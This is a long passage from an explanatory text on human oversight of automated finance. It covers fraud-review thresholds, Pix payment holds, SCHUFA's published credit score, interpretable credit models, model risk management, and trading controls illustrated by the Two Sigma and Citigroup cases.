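A bank can also choose cases by what an error would cost. The amount, the chance of recovering the money and the customer's circumstances all affect this, and the bank can include them in the calculation as part of the cost of a missed fraud. If the loss equals the payment amount and the other figures stay the same, the review range shifts considerably.

| Payment | Review pays between |
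| --- | --- |
| €90 | 7.1% and 65% |
| €900 | 0.73% and 17.8% |
| €9,000 | 0.07% and 2.2% |

The system blocks the largest payment without review if the probability of fraud is above 2.2%, because an analyst would miss a fifth of the frauds. This may be wrong if the payment is a deposit on a flat and the buyer could lose the flat. If a wrongful block costs €450 instead of €45, review is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is between about 0.35% and 19%.

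Irreversibility affects the threshold in a similar way. If the bank expected to recover half of a €900 fraud, the lower threshold would double to about 1.45%. For a customer whose entire savings are €900, the harm is greater than the sum, so the bank might count it as several thousand euros. The bank's managers have to make a moral judgement about how much more to count. A higher figure protects this customer from fraud but also means the bank holds or blocks more of their honest payments.

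A fixed rule based on stakes, such as reviewing every payment over €5,000, doesn't depend on the model's estimate, so it can catch confident errors that routing by uncertainty would miss. But it also takes up analysts' time with large legitimate payments, and fraudsters can split a transfer to stay below the limit. A bank could use the cost calculation for most payments and keep fixed triggers for the few where even an unlikely error would be unacceptable, which might include payments made by AI agents.

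Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) argue in *AI and Human Oversight* that the form of oversight should match the level of risk, but they do not test this on data. They give fraud detection as an example of a system that people can monitor and occasionally correct without slowing it down. This is doubtful for irreversible payments, because an analyst who notices the fraud a few minutes later may be too late to stop it.

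### Holding a payment

A Pix payment settles in seconds, and the payer's bank cannot take it back. The official recovery mechanism returned 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims in 2025. Zeimarani and colleagues describe a case from the central bank's training material in which the accounts that received the victims' money forwarded it within two to four minutes. R$863,000 passed through four layers of accounts in under five hours.

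The payer's bank may hold a suspicious Pix payment for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 minutes at night, which gives an analyst time to stop it. The payment goes through if nobody decides in time, so it doesn't need the analyst's approval. A shortage of analysts therefore harms fraud victims. If banks refused payments when holds expired, the shortage would instead harm honest customers by blocking their payments.

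Zeimarani and colleagues simulated about a million accounts to see how much a hold achieves. They compared fixed thresholds for review and blocking with a rule that never blocks automatically and raises the review threshold as the queue grows.

| Rule | Victims' money lost, six analysts | Victims' money lost, three analysts | Holds that expired, three analysts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 78.5% | 78.5% | – |
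| Fixed thresholds | 12.1% | 32.0% | 77% |
| Threshold that rises with the queue | 22.1% | 31.4% | 12% |

With six analysts, the fixed thresholds did better because the software blocked the most suspicious payments without using the analysts' time. With three, that advantage disappeared because most holds expired before anyone looked at them. According to the cost calculation, both thresholds should move with the queue, but neither rule does this. Scheduling also mattered. Under the fixed thresholds, 52% of holds expired when the bank spread its analysts' hours evenly over the day, and 2% when it scheduled the same hours to match the flow of payments.

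The simulated losses are probably too low. The simulation assumes that every bank applies the same rule, and the researchers assumed the analysts' speed and accuracy. Their main fraud model may also be better than real ones. With a weaker model, 57.4% of the money was lost under the fixed thresholds. With the weakest model they tried, the software blocked about 423,000 honest payments, and the estimated harm to those customers was more than seven times the value of the fraud at stake.

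A hold might also help without an analyst, by giving victims time to change their minds. Based on complaint statistics, the simulation assumes that 35% of victims react quickly, half of them within 20 minutes. The other 65% typically take about five days, far longer than any hold. If victims reacted equally quickly while a payment was on hold, roughly one in six could cancel within 20 minutes.

Human review makes some honest customers wait. In the simulation, six analysts working with fixed thresholds wrongly refused 361 honest payments in 20 days. Analysts are assumed to refuse 3% of the honest payments they review, so about 12,000 honest payments must have waited for a decision, or roughly one in 2,000. Most of those customers would hardly notice the delay, but someone at a petrol pump or a market stall might be unable to leave until the payment arrived.

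The simulation includes the harm of a wrongful block but not the inconvenience of waiting while a payment is held. In the worked example, if a hold cost each honest customer €5 in inconvenience, the lower threshold for review would rise from 0.73% to 1.4%. The bank would then hold fewer payments and let more fraud through.

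## Building scoring models that people can inspect and change

Routing rules determine who handles a case, but they leave the model unchanged. To control the model itself, people have to know what data it uses, predict how its output will change when the data change, alter it deliberately, and stop anyone from altering it without permission.

### Twelve published criteria

SCHUFA, the German agency whose scores the CJEU had treated as decisions, introduced a new scoring system on 17 March 2026. According to Mondaq, the new system uses 12 criteria, while the old one used about 250 data attributes. Consumers receive a published number of points for each criterion, for a total between 100 and 999. SCHUFA calls the new score the world's first completely transparent credit score. Consumers can add up the points themselves, and companies see the same total. Before the reform, consumers saw a general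 score that differed from the ones lenders used.

Suppose a nurse moved to Leipzig three months ago. Her last electricity bill and two reminders went to her old flat, and the supplier reported her to SCHUFA. She paid last month, as soon as she found out. She now wants to buy a washing machine in instalments from a shop that refuses anyone with fewer than 709 points. The table uses point values from SCHUFA's website, as reported in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026).

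| Criterion | The nurse | Points | Below the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment problems | One, settled last month | 100 | 164 |
| Oldest bank contract | 21 years | 69 | 0 |
| Oldest credit card | 16 years | 81 | 0 |
| Time at current address | 3 months | 0 | 94 |
| Newest revolving credit line | None | 36 | 0 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past year | None | 117 | 0 |
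| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | One | 99 | 0 |
| New instalment loans, past year | None | 66 | 0 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | No loan | 61 | 0 |
| Status of instalment loans | No loan | 9 | 10 |
| Mortgage or guarantee | None | 0 | 55 |
| Identity check | Done | 38 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **676** | **323** |

The shop refuses her. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* gives SCHUFA's own breakdown, in which about 82% of people score 709 or more, so she is in a fairly small minority. The last column lists the reasons from largest to smallest: the late bill, the new address and the lack of a mortgage. The order depends on what her score is compared with. If it were compared with a typical tenant's score instead of the maximum, the lack of a mortgage would not count as a reason.

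The table also gives the nurse something specific to object to. Her move lowered her score by 258 points, because it caused the late bill as well as the new address. Without it she would have 934. She can predict her future score too. A year after she paid the bill, she will get 135 points for that criterion instead of 100, which would raise her score to 711 if nothing else changed.

If SCHUFA gave everyone the full 94 points for their address, the nurse would score 770 and get her washing machine. The shop would also approve other people just below the cut-off, including some who would not pay. Suppose the change lifts 1,000 of the shop's applicants over 709, and the shop earns €60 on each one who pays and loses €700 on each one who defaults. If 50 default, the shop gains €22,000. If 100 default, it loses €16,000. The shop has no repayment records for people it refused, so it would need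 SCHUFA's data on how they paid other companies to know which result to expect.

The published points let the nurse inspect the model and predict its output, but only SCHUFA can change it. The shop can move its cut-off or ask an employee to look at cases like hers, but she can do neither.

Apfelpage's *SCHUFA startet ihren neuen Score* points out that people can now see the weights but not how they were derived. The nurse can confirm that a recent move lowers her score by 94 points, but she cannot check whether people who have just moved really default more often. Many companies also still use older scores. Jäger reports that only about a quarter of SCHUFA's partners would adopt the new score at first, and that banks would not use it until 2028. The courier's bank may therefore refuse her because of an older score that she cannot recalculate.

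An investigation covered in ntv's *Bericht* (September 2026) found that SCHUFA also works with credit scores that consumers cannot see. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can get additional credit data on request and that SCHUFA rejected the charge of opacity. If a lender relies on this extra data, a consumer who correctly recalculates the published score may still not know why the lender refused them.

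Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) collected complaints about the new score from March to May 2026. In its *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a man with more than €300,000 in cash and no debts understandably objects to his score of 695. The score may still be correct by its own rules, because none of the 12 criteria measures income or savings. Another man wanted SCHUFA to correct how long he had lived at his address and learned that he would first have to pay for an official certificate. The federation's advisers selected striking cases, so the complaints don't show how common such problems are. A new German law on scoring, in force since November 2026, sets more detailed requirements for transparency and the use of data.

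### Additive models and constraints

A points score is a simple additive model: each fact makes its own contribution, and the contributions add up to the result. Most banks' default models work in a similar way. They use logistic regression, which adds up contributions to the logarithm of the odds of default:

*log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …*

Here *p* is the probability of default, each *x* is a fact about the applicant and each *b* is the weight of that fact. If every missed payment has a weight of 0.7, each one roughly doubles the odds of default. An applicant with a 5% risk has odds of 1 to 19, and one more missed payment raises them to about 2 to 19, a risk of about 9.5%.

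A single weight can only describe a straight line. An extra €500 a month probably matters more to someone who earns €1,500 than to someone who earns €6,000, and logistic regression misses this unless the developers first group incomes into bands. Generalised additive models replace each weight with a curve:

*log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …*

Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) explain in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* how one such model, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), learns its curves. The software uses one fact, such as income, to fit a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the income curve. It then moves on to the next fact, cycling through all the facts up to ten thousand times. The finished model stores one curve per fact and predicts from those curves, so developers can plot everything it will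 do with a given fact. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls the resulting explanations exact because they consist of the same contributions that the model adds up.

An EBM can also include interactions, which are extra terms for pairs of facts and are harder to check. On data from LendingClub, Schwartz and colleagues found an interaction that marked people with high incomes and small loans as riskier than people with low incomes and large loans. The separate curves for income and loan size looked sensible. Adding nine interactions improved the model's performance by at most 0.4%, so a bank could reasonably leave them out.

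Developers can rule out some oddities in advance with a monotonic constraint, which allows a score to move in only one direction as a fact changes. With everything else equal, a higher income may never increase the estimated risk, and more arrears may never reduce it. Suppose a bank's records show these default rates, with 1,000 borrowers in each income band:

| Monthly income | Observed default rate | With the constraint |
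| --- | --- | --- |
| Under €1,500 | 9% | 9% |
| €1,500–2,000 | 6% | 6.5% |
| €2,000–2,500 | 7% | 6.5% |
| Over €2,500 | 4% | 4% |

The higher risk in the third band could easily be due to chance. Without the constraint, a pay rise from €1,950 to €2,050 would increase an applicant's estimated risk and might lead the lender to refuse the loan. The constraint merges the two middle bands and assigns both their average risk.

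The real relationship between an input and credit risk sometimes changes direction. SCHUFA awards 9 points to someone who has never had an instalment loan, none to someone who is still repaying one and 19 to someone who has repaid one, so a rule that more borrowing must always lower the score would discard useful information. Such rules also apply only when everything else is equal. When the courier left her salaried job, she might have immediately earned more and still received a worse score, because her time in her current work went back to zero.

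### Explaining a complex model afterwards

Many machine-learning models do not calculate a separate contribution for each fact. XGBoost, which is popular for credit scoring, adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which may use several facts together. Banks that use such models often rely on a second program to explain their results.

Schwartz and colleagues describe the two most common methods for explaining a complex model's predictions. LIME takes cases similar to the applicant's and fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions for them. SHAP uses a formula from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its players. It calculates how much the prediction changes when each fact about the applicant is added to the others, and averages this change over every order in which the facts could be added.

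Imagine a complex model that uses only two facts about the nurse:

| Facts supplied to the model | Estimated risk |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 4% |
| Late bill only | 10% |
| Recent move only | 6% |
| Both | 20% |

The late bill adds 6 percentage points if it is included first and 14 if it is included second. SHAP takes the average and attributes 10 points to the bill. The move adds 2 points if it is included first and 10 if second, so its share is 6. Together they account for the full rise from 4% to 20%.

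The arithmetic is correct, but the nurse could easily misread it. An explanation that attributes 6 points to the move seems to imply that her risk would be 14% if she had not moved, but the model would put it at 10%. SHAP divides up a prediction the model has already made, and does not directly show how the model would respond to a change. To find that out, someone has to run the model again with the changed fact. In an additive model measured in points, a fact's contribution equals the effect of removing it.

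Explanations can also be unfaithful, meaning they misdescribe how the model works. LIME's simple model may fit the complex one badly. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, cite research in which explanations from such methods changed materially after small changes to the data or the sampling. Two almost identical applicants could then receive different reasons for the same refusal. Schwartz and colleagues note that when two facts usually go together, SHAP sometimes gives one a positive value and the other a negative one, so a large loan and a large monthly payment might appear to cancel out.

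A faithful explanation does not change the model. If a bank decides that its model gives too much weight to whether someone recently moved home, developers using an additive model can flatten the curve for that factor and work out exactly whose scores will change. With XGBoost, they would probably have to retrain the model, and the new trees can change the scores of people who never moved. A bank that rents its model from a supplier may be unable even to retrain it.

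### What an inspectable model costs in accuracy

Banks have a reason to accept these difficulties if complex models predict much better than simple ones. Researchers usually compare models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Third model |
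| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LendingClub loans (Schwartz and colleagues) | 0.665 | 0.669 | 0.674, EBM |
| Taiwanese credit cards (Kanziga and colleagues) | 0.719 | 0.775 | 0.776, hybrid |
| East African survey (Kanziga and colleagues) | 0.854 | 0.873 | 0.869, hybrid |

The inspectable EBM performed best on the LendingClub data, although all three models were close. Schwartz and colleagues trained the models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from the following three and a half years, which is roughly how a bank would use them. They did not tune the models extensively, and a better-tuned XGBoost might have outperformed the EBM. They also found that about ten facts predicted default nearly as well as the full set of more than 80. SCHUFA could therefore plausibly cut its list to 12 without losing much accuracy, though the two datasets are very different.

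On the Taiwanese data, however, XGBoost outperformed logistic regression. Out of 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a borrower who repaid, it put 775 in the right order, compared with 719 for logistic regression. Kanziga and colleagues also cite a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which models that combine many predictors typically gained 3 to 5 AUC points, or 0.03 to 0.05 on the scale in the table. Even a small gain can be worth a lot to a large lender. Schwartz and colleagues cite estimates that machine learning could reduce the capital a bank must hold by 12.4% to 17%.

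Supporters of inspectable models can reply that the Taiwanese comparison is between XGBoost and logistic regression, so it doesn't show how much of the gap an EBM would have closed. For ordinary loan data, the LendingClub result suggests that a bank should at least try an additive model before adopting a complex one. The European Banking Authority has likewise recommended that banks avoid overly complex models where simpler ones produce similar results.

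The hybrid model is a compromise that starts with a logistic regression and adds an XGBoost correction for its remaining errors. Kanziga and colleagues measure how much of each prediction comes from the regression, which is the inspectable part. If the regression estimates 30% and the correction adds 10 percentage points, the inspectable share is 30/40, or 75%. They class predictions with a share below 70% as opaque.

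In the East African data, the hybrid made opaque predictions more often for some groups than for others. The rate differed by 18 percentage points between rural and urban people and by 32 points between people with at most primary education and those with more, but hardly at all between men and women. If lenders used such a model, the people with the least schooling would most often get the decisions that are hardest to explain.

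Part of this pattern comes from the measure itself. A correction of 5 percentage points leaves an inspectable share of 92% if the regression estimated 60%, but only 67% if it estimated 10%. The survey contained no loan data, so the model predicted who had a bank account instead. Rural and less educated people are less likely to have one, so their estimates are lower and they are more likely to fall in the opaque group, even if their corrections are no larger. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge this property of the measure and suggest a different scale for future work.

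### Testing, releasing and restoring a model

People who can change a model can also make it worse. Banks guard against this through model risk management, their procedures for approving, testing, monitoring and changing models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the main steps for American banks, and banks elsewhere could follow them too.

Suppose the courier's bank has noticed that its analysts keep correcting the averaged incomes of newly self-employed people. Its developers build a new version of the model that gives more weight to the last six months of income. Before the bank uses it, people who did not build it should validate it. They check whether giving recent income more weight makes sense, test the new version on loans from a later period than the ones it learned from, and compare its estimates with what borrowers repaid. They should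 look at the results for couriers and other self-employed people separately, because good results for salaried customers could hide bad results for the self-employed.

The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get the model changed. A validator who reports to the head of lending and whose objections only delay the launch lacks the necessary independence and standing. Someone with authority then approves that version of the model for a stated purpose. If the bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve's guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

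Even an approved version can go wrong on live data. Many firms first run a new model alongside the old one without using its results, and then let it decide a small share of cases. This quickly exposes technical faults, such as a field that the software reads in cents instead of euros, but it is much less useful for judging credit quality. Suppose the new version approves 1,200 of 2,000 applications in a year, and the bank expects 3% of those borrowers, or 36, to default. Chance alone could easily produce anything from 24 to 48 defaults, so the bank might not notice if the true default rate rose to 4%.

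After the full release, the bank has to watch for drift, a change in the applicants or the economy that makes the model less reliable. Defaults take months to appear, so banks also monitor the scores. A common measure is the population stability index. To calculate it, the bank multiplies the change in each score band's share of applicants by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results.

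| Score band | Share at approval | Share now | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |
| **Index** | | | **0.137** |

A widely used rule of thumb is to investigate when the index is above 0.1 and act when it is above 0.25. The index cannot identify the cause, so a person has to find it. For example, the bank may have advertised to delivery workers, in which case the scores could be right, or a data supplier may have started leaving out part of people's income.

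Version records let a bank undo a change to a scoring model. For each version, the bank needs to keep the code, the parameters (the stored numbers that determine how the model behaves), the training data, the cut-offs, the test results and the name of whoever approved it. The bank should also record the version number behind each loan decision.

If the new version misreads seasonal incomes, the bank can go back to the previous one within minutes, as long as it still receives all the data the old version needs. The bank can use the version numbers to find the people whom the faulty version refused and score them again. It can also use them to trace who approved the model that refused the courier.

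### The American guidance of April 2026

Three US regulators issued the guidance together on 17 April 2026: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It replaced a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models and the 2011 guidance that had become the standard reference for bank models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

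The regulators expect the new text to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe practices. The text therefore describes good practice in some detail but gives a validator little support when a manager wants to skip a step.

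Its definition of a model covers methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, such as logistic regression, EBMs and XGBoost. It excludes fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The if-then rules behind the German traffic lights determine the outcome of most applications, but they might fall outside the definition if an American bank used them.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models. Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to score the courier and a language model to summarise her tax filings for the analyst. The guidance covers the score but not the summary, even if the analyst relies mostly on the summary. The footnote leaves the choice of controls for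 such tools to the bank's own risk management.

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that rules written for statistical models fit language models poorly, but objects that regulators removed the old framework for these systems without replacing it. It says the 2011 guidance existed because, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had relied on models that underestimated how badly markets could move together, and too few people had challenged them. Supporters see the exclusion of language models as room to innovate, and the American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance. In April the OCC said that regulators planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

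### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

All these procedures assume that the model a firm runs is the one it approved. At Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades using predictive models, this was not always true. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued an order against two of the firm's companies. The SEC found that employees had recognised by March 2019 that weaknesses in the firm's models could harm clients' returns. Modellers had write access to a database of model parameters, so they could change how a model behaved without anyone else's approval. Two Sigma did not deal with the problem until August 2023.

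In the meantime, a modeller had made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. In a separate case, the SEC accuses Jian Wu of secretly manipulating at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 to increase his pay (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). The U.S. Department of Justice has also announced criminal charges against him, alleging that the manipulation earned him an undeserved multimillion-dollar award.

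The changes led Two Sigma to make trades it would not otherwise have made. Some clients' funds and accounts earned about $165 million less as a result, while others earned over $400 million more. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also covered a breach of whistleblower rules in its agreements with departing employees.

The gains were larger than the losses, so anyone who watched only the firm's total returns might have seen no reason to worry. Independent validation before release would not have been enough either, because it cannot detect later changes. The most direct remedy was to remove modellers' write access to the live parameters and have a second person release every change. Two Sigma could have done this in 2019, more than two years before the alleged manipulation began.

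An automatic check could have backed up the access rule. When a firm approves a model, software can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. The trading system recalculates the fingerprint each time it loads the model and does not run if the two codes differ. If the firm had stored the approved fingerprint where modellers could not edit it, this check would have exposed the first altered parameter the next time the system loaded that model. It would not have caught a harmful change that a colleague had approved, so the colleague also needs to understand what the parameter does and be free to reject the change.

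## Limits that block a trading order before it reaches the market

A model can send a wrong order even if nobody has tampered with it, and fast trading leaves no time for a person to check each order first. Suppose the algorithm selling the pension fund's two million shares splits them into 4,000 orders of 500 shares each. Spending five seconds checking each order would take more than five and a half hours in total, and most of the orders would reach the exchange with out-of-date prices.

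A pre-trade control can block an order before it reaches a trading venue such as a stock exchange. People have to set limits in advance on size, price and speed that no sensible order would exceed, and software checks every order against them. The drawback is that the people who set a limit have to guess the circumstances in which it will apply.

### The limits that EU law requires

Investment firms in the EU must follow *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which adds detail to MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading. Article 15 of RTS 6 requires five kinds of limit. The table applies them to the fund's sale, with the shares trading at €20 and invented figures for the limits.

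| Control | What it measures | Example | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price collar | The price of an order | No sale more than 3% below the last price | Ten times too many shares at a normal price |
| Maximum order value | Price times number of shares | €50,000 per order | Thousands of small orders that add up to far too much |
| Maximum order volume | Number of shares | 2,000 per order | A small number of very expensive shares |
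| Message limit | New, changed and cancelled orders | 50 messages a second | A few huge orders |
| Repeated-execution throttle | How often a strategy has run | Stop after 100 runs | A mistake in the first run |

Price collars have to limit the total price move over a period of time as well as the move from each order. Twenty orders that each sold at 1% below the previous price would all pass a 3% collar, but together they would lower the price by 18%.

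The volume limit still works when price data are missing, so it does not duplicate the value limit. Software needs a price to calculate an order's value but only has to count shares to check its volume.

Each firm chooses the values of its own limits. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's national supervisors, expects traders, risk managers and compliance staff to set them together, with help from the IT department (ESMA, briefing on algorithmic trading, 26 February 2026).

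A firm may send an order that a control has blocked only in exceptional circumstances, for that one trade and temporarily. Risk managers must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. When a throttle switches off a trading system, a designated employee must switch it back on.

If the trader typed 20 million shares instead of 2 million, the algorithm would send 40,000 orders of 500 shares, and each would pass the limits on value and volume. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply these limits to the original instruction (the parent order) as well as to the small orders (the child orders). Software should also add up the child orders as they go out, so that an algorithm stuck in a loop cannot sell more than the parent order allows.

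None of the five controls would detect it if the trader bought two million shares instead of selling them. The limits respond to some of the fund's reasons, such as not selling at an absurd price, but not to the purpose of the sale.

### Testing and first release

RTS 6 also requires firms to test an algorithm in an environment separate from their live systems. The tests must show that the algorithm does nothing unintended, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off if necessary. A person designated by senior management then authorises its release. At least once a year, firms must test whether their systems and controls can cope with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

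Before the first release, the firm limits how many different securities the algorithm may trade, at what prices, in what amounts and on how many venues. The fund's broker might let a new algorithm sell three companies' shares on one exchange, up to €1 million in total, and watch it closely before allowing more.

Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money complied with RTS 6 and found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. Firms released algorithms in stages and sent small pilot trades first. But some simulated only a narrow range of market conditions, and firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations.

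Tests also have to cover the links between systems. In January 2021, technology staff at Citigroup's London trading company switched off a check in one system because another system already ran it. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the controls on duplicate orders, volume and price. In May, the system began sending orders for a single share at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed, and staff stopped the orders within 18 minutes, after the system had generated 1,066,493 of them.

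The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises Britain's largest banks and investment firms, later investigated the company's controls. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) criticises the company for testing its systems one by one instead of following orders through all of them. A firm can test the whole chain by sending deliberately excessive orders through a test copy of it and confirming that the software blocks each one.

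The SEC adopted a shorter rule for the United States in 2010. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, break limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks directly and exclusively, so a customer cannot use the broker's access to send unchecked orders. The broker's chief executive must certify compliance every year. The rule leaves more to the broker than RTS 6 does, because it does not prescribe message limits, throttles or a restricted first release.

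### Citigroup's mistaken sale on 2 May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in London, a trader at the same Citigroup company wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The trader used a basket order, which covers many shares in a single instruction. The order form had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index.

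According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created $444 billion of orders to sell shares in 349 companies across 13 countries.

Another field on the screen normally multiplied the units by the index price, which would have exposed the mistake. But the price feed was down, and the software used −1 as the price. The field displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields displayed the true value, but the trader checked only this one.

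At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and 646 soft warnings. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without reading the whole list. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom. Because price data was missing, it showed only a message that the system could not find a figure.

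A final window put the value of the remaining 291 orders at about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163bn |
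| Still active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Sold before the cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The first orders went out at 08:56:40. At 09:07 the trader saw in a risk report that the desk had sold far more European shares than it should have. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after the selling began. Two other teams were responsible for watching the trading live, but neither warned the trader.

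The algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day, which left time to prevent most of it. It sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. But an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes, well before the trader noticed anything wrong.

Nordic markets fell further, by about 6.5% in Denmark, 7% in Finland and 8% in Sweden, according to Mondo Visione's *Decision By The Nasdaq Stockholm Disciplinary Committee Regarding Citigroup Global Markets Europe* (2024). Prices returned to roughly their earlier levels after about seven minutes, but an investor who had sold at the bottom would not have got the money back. The holiday probably made the fall worse, since Cyprus Mail's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday-thinned trading* (2022) reported less trading than usual.

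The FCA wrote only that the fall "coincided" with Citigroup's orders, but Nasdaq Stockholm's disciplinary committee saw no reason to doubt that the trader's actions and Citigroup's weak controls had set off the fall and caused most of it.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined the London company £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine also covered failings since 2018. Nasdaq Stockholm fined Citigroup's European company a further 6 million Swedish kronor.

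### Hard blocks and soft blocks

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket's value without anyone having to decide, but the trader overrode all 646 soft blocks with one click.

The hard blocks still let far too much through. One capped each order at $2 billion and another at 200 million shares. The 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million, more than 11 times the value of the whole basket the trader had meant to sell.

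Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, most recently set at $4 billion, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the entire basket, as would a hard block on orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume. The London company had such a limit for orders that went straight to an exchange or broker, but not for those that went through its trading algorithms.

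The soft blocks were poorly designed, and traders dismissed them out of habit. The trader would have had to scroll through about 40 screens to read every warning. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader had reported that the same window often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. In the same year, the company's internal auditors found that nobody was monitoring whether overrides of soft blocks in this system were appropriate, so managers had little chance of finding out about the habit.

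ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. If the window had asked for the total value of the basket, the trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and the software could have rejected the answer. A clearer display alone might not have been enough, because the trader clicked "OK" under a figure of $196 billion.

The desk had a soft limit of $100 million on the total value of a basket, but the software let the trader continue when missing price data prevented it from calculating the total. A safer design would block any order whose value the software cannot calculate.

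Traders must also not be able to change a hard limit themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on another Citigroup desk made about 985 changes to the maximum value in a system that gives clients price quotes. They did not know that company policy required approval for these changes, and they did not get it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but a limit that traders can raise whenever they like is in practice a soft block. ESMA also considers any block that a trading desk can override to be a soft block, and says that traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones.

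### How tight a limit should be

Citigroup's trading system also suspended an order for a share when the price had moved too far since the order arrived. The threshold was 5% until March 2020, when staff raised it to 15% because the pandemic had made prices unusually volatile. Nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On 2 May 2022 the system suspended only eight of the mistaken orders. The FCA found that with a 5% threshold it would have suspended more of them and reduced the amount sold.

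Staff had an understandable reason to loosen the limit in 2020, because a tight one stops many legitimate trades in a volatile market. But a loose limit may let through the mistakes it is meant to stop.

A hypothetical desk trades 10,000 baskets a year. Of these, 600 are worth more than $100 million, 40 more than $500 million and none more than $4 billion. Once a year, a trader types an extra zero and turns a sale of $58 million into one of $580 million. Buying back the extra $522 million of shares costs the firm 1% of their value, or $5.2 million. Each legitimate basket that a hard block stops costs $3,000 in delay and staff time.

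| Hard limit per basket | Legitimate baskets stopped | Cost of stopping them | Cost of the mistake | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100m | 600 | $1.8m | 0 | $1.8m |
| $500m | 40 | $0.12m | 0 | $0.12m |
| $4bn | 0 | 0 | $5.2m | $5.2m |

The middle limit is by far the cheapest. The $4 billion limit, which Citigroup introduced in London after the incident, never blocks a legitimate order on this desk, but it doesn't stop the mistake either. Citigroup also reduced its limit for each order within a basket from $2 billion to $250 million, which would catch some errors that the basket limit misses.

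With a $100 million limit and 250 trading days a year, risk managers would have to consider two or three exceptions a day, although RTS 6 reserves these for exceptional circumstances. The managers might soon approve exceptions as automatically as the trader clicked through the warnings.

Even the $500 million limit does not catch every extra zero. A $40 million basket entered as $400 million would pass. A soft block at $100 million would produce a warning, but the desk would also see 600 warnings about legitimate baskets over the year. The desk could instead set separate limits for each client. If one client's baskets had never exceeded $50 million, a hard limit of $100 million for that client would stop the mistake and probably very few legitimate trades.

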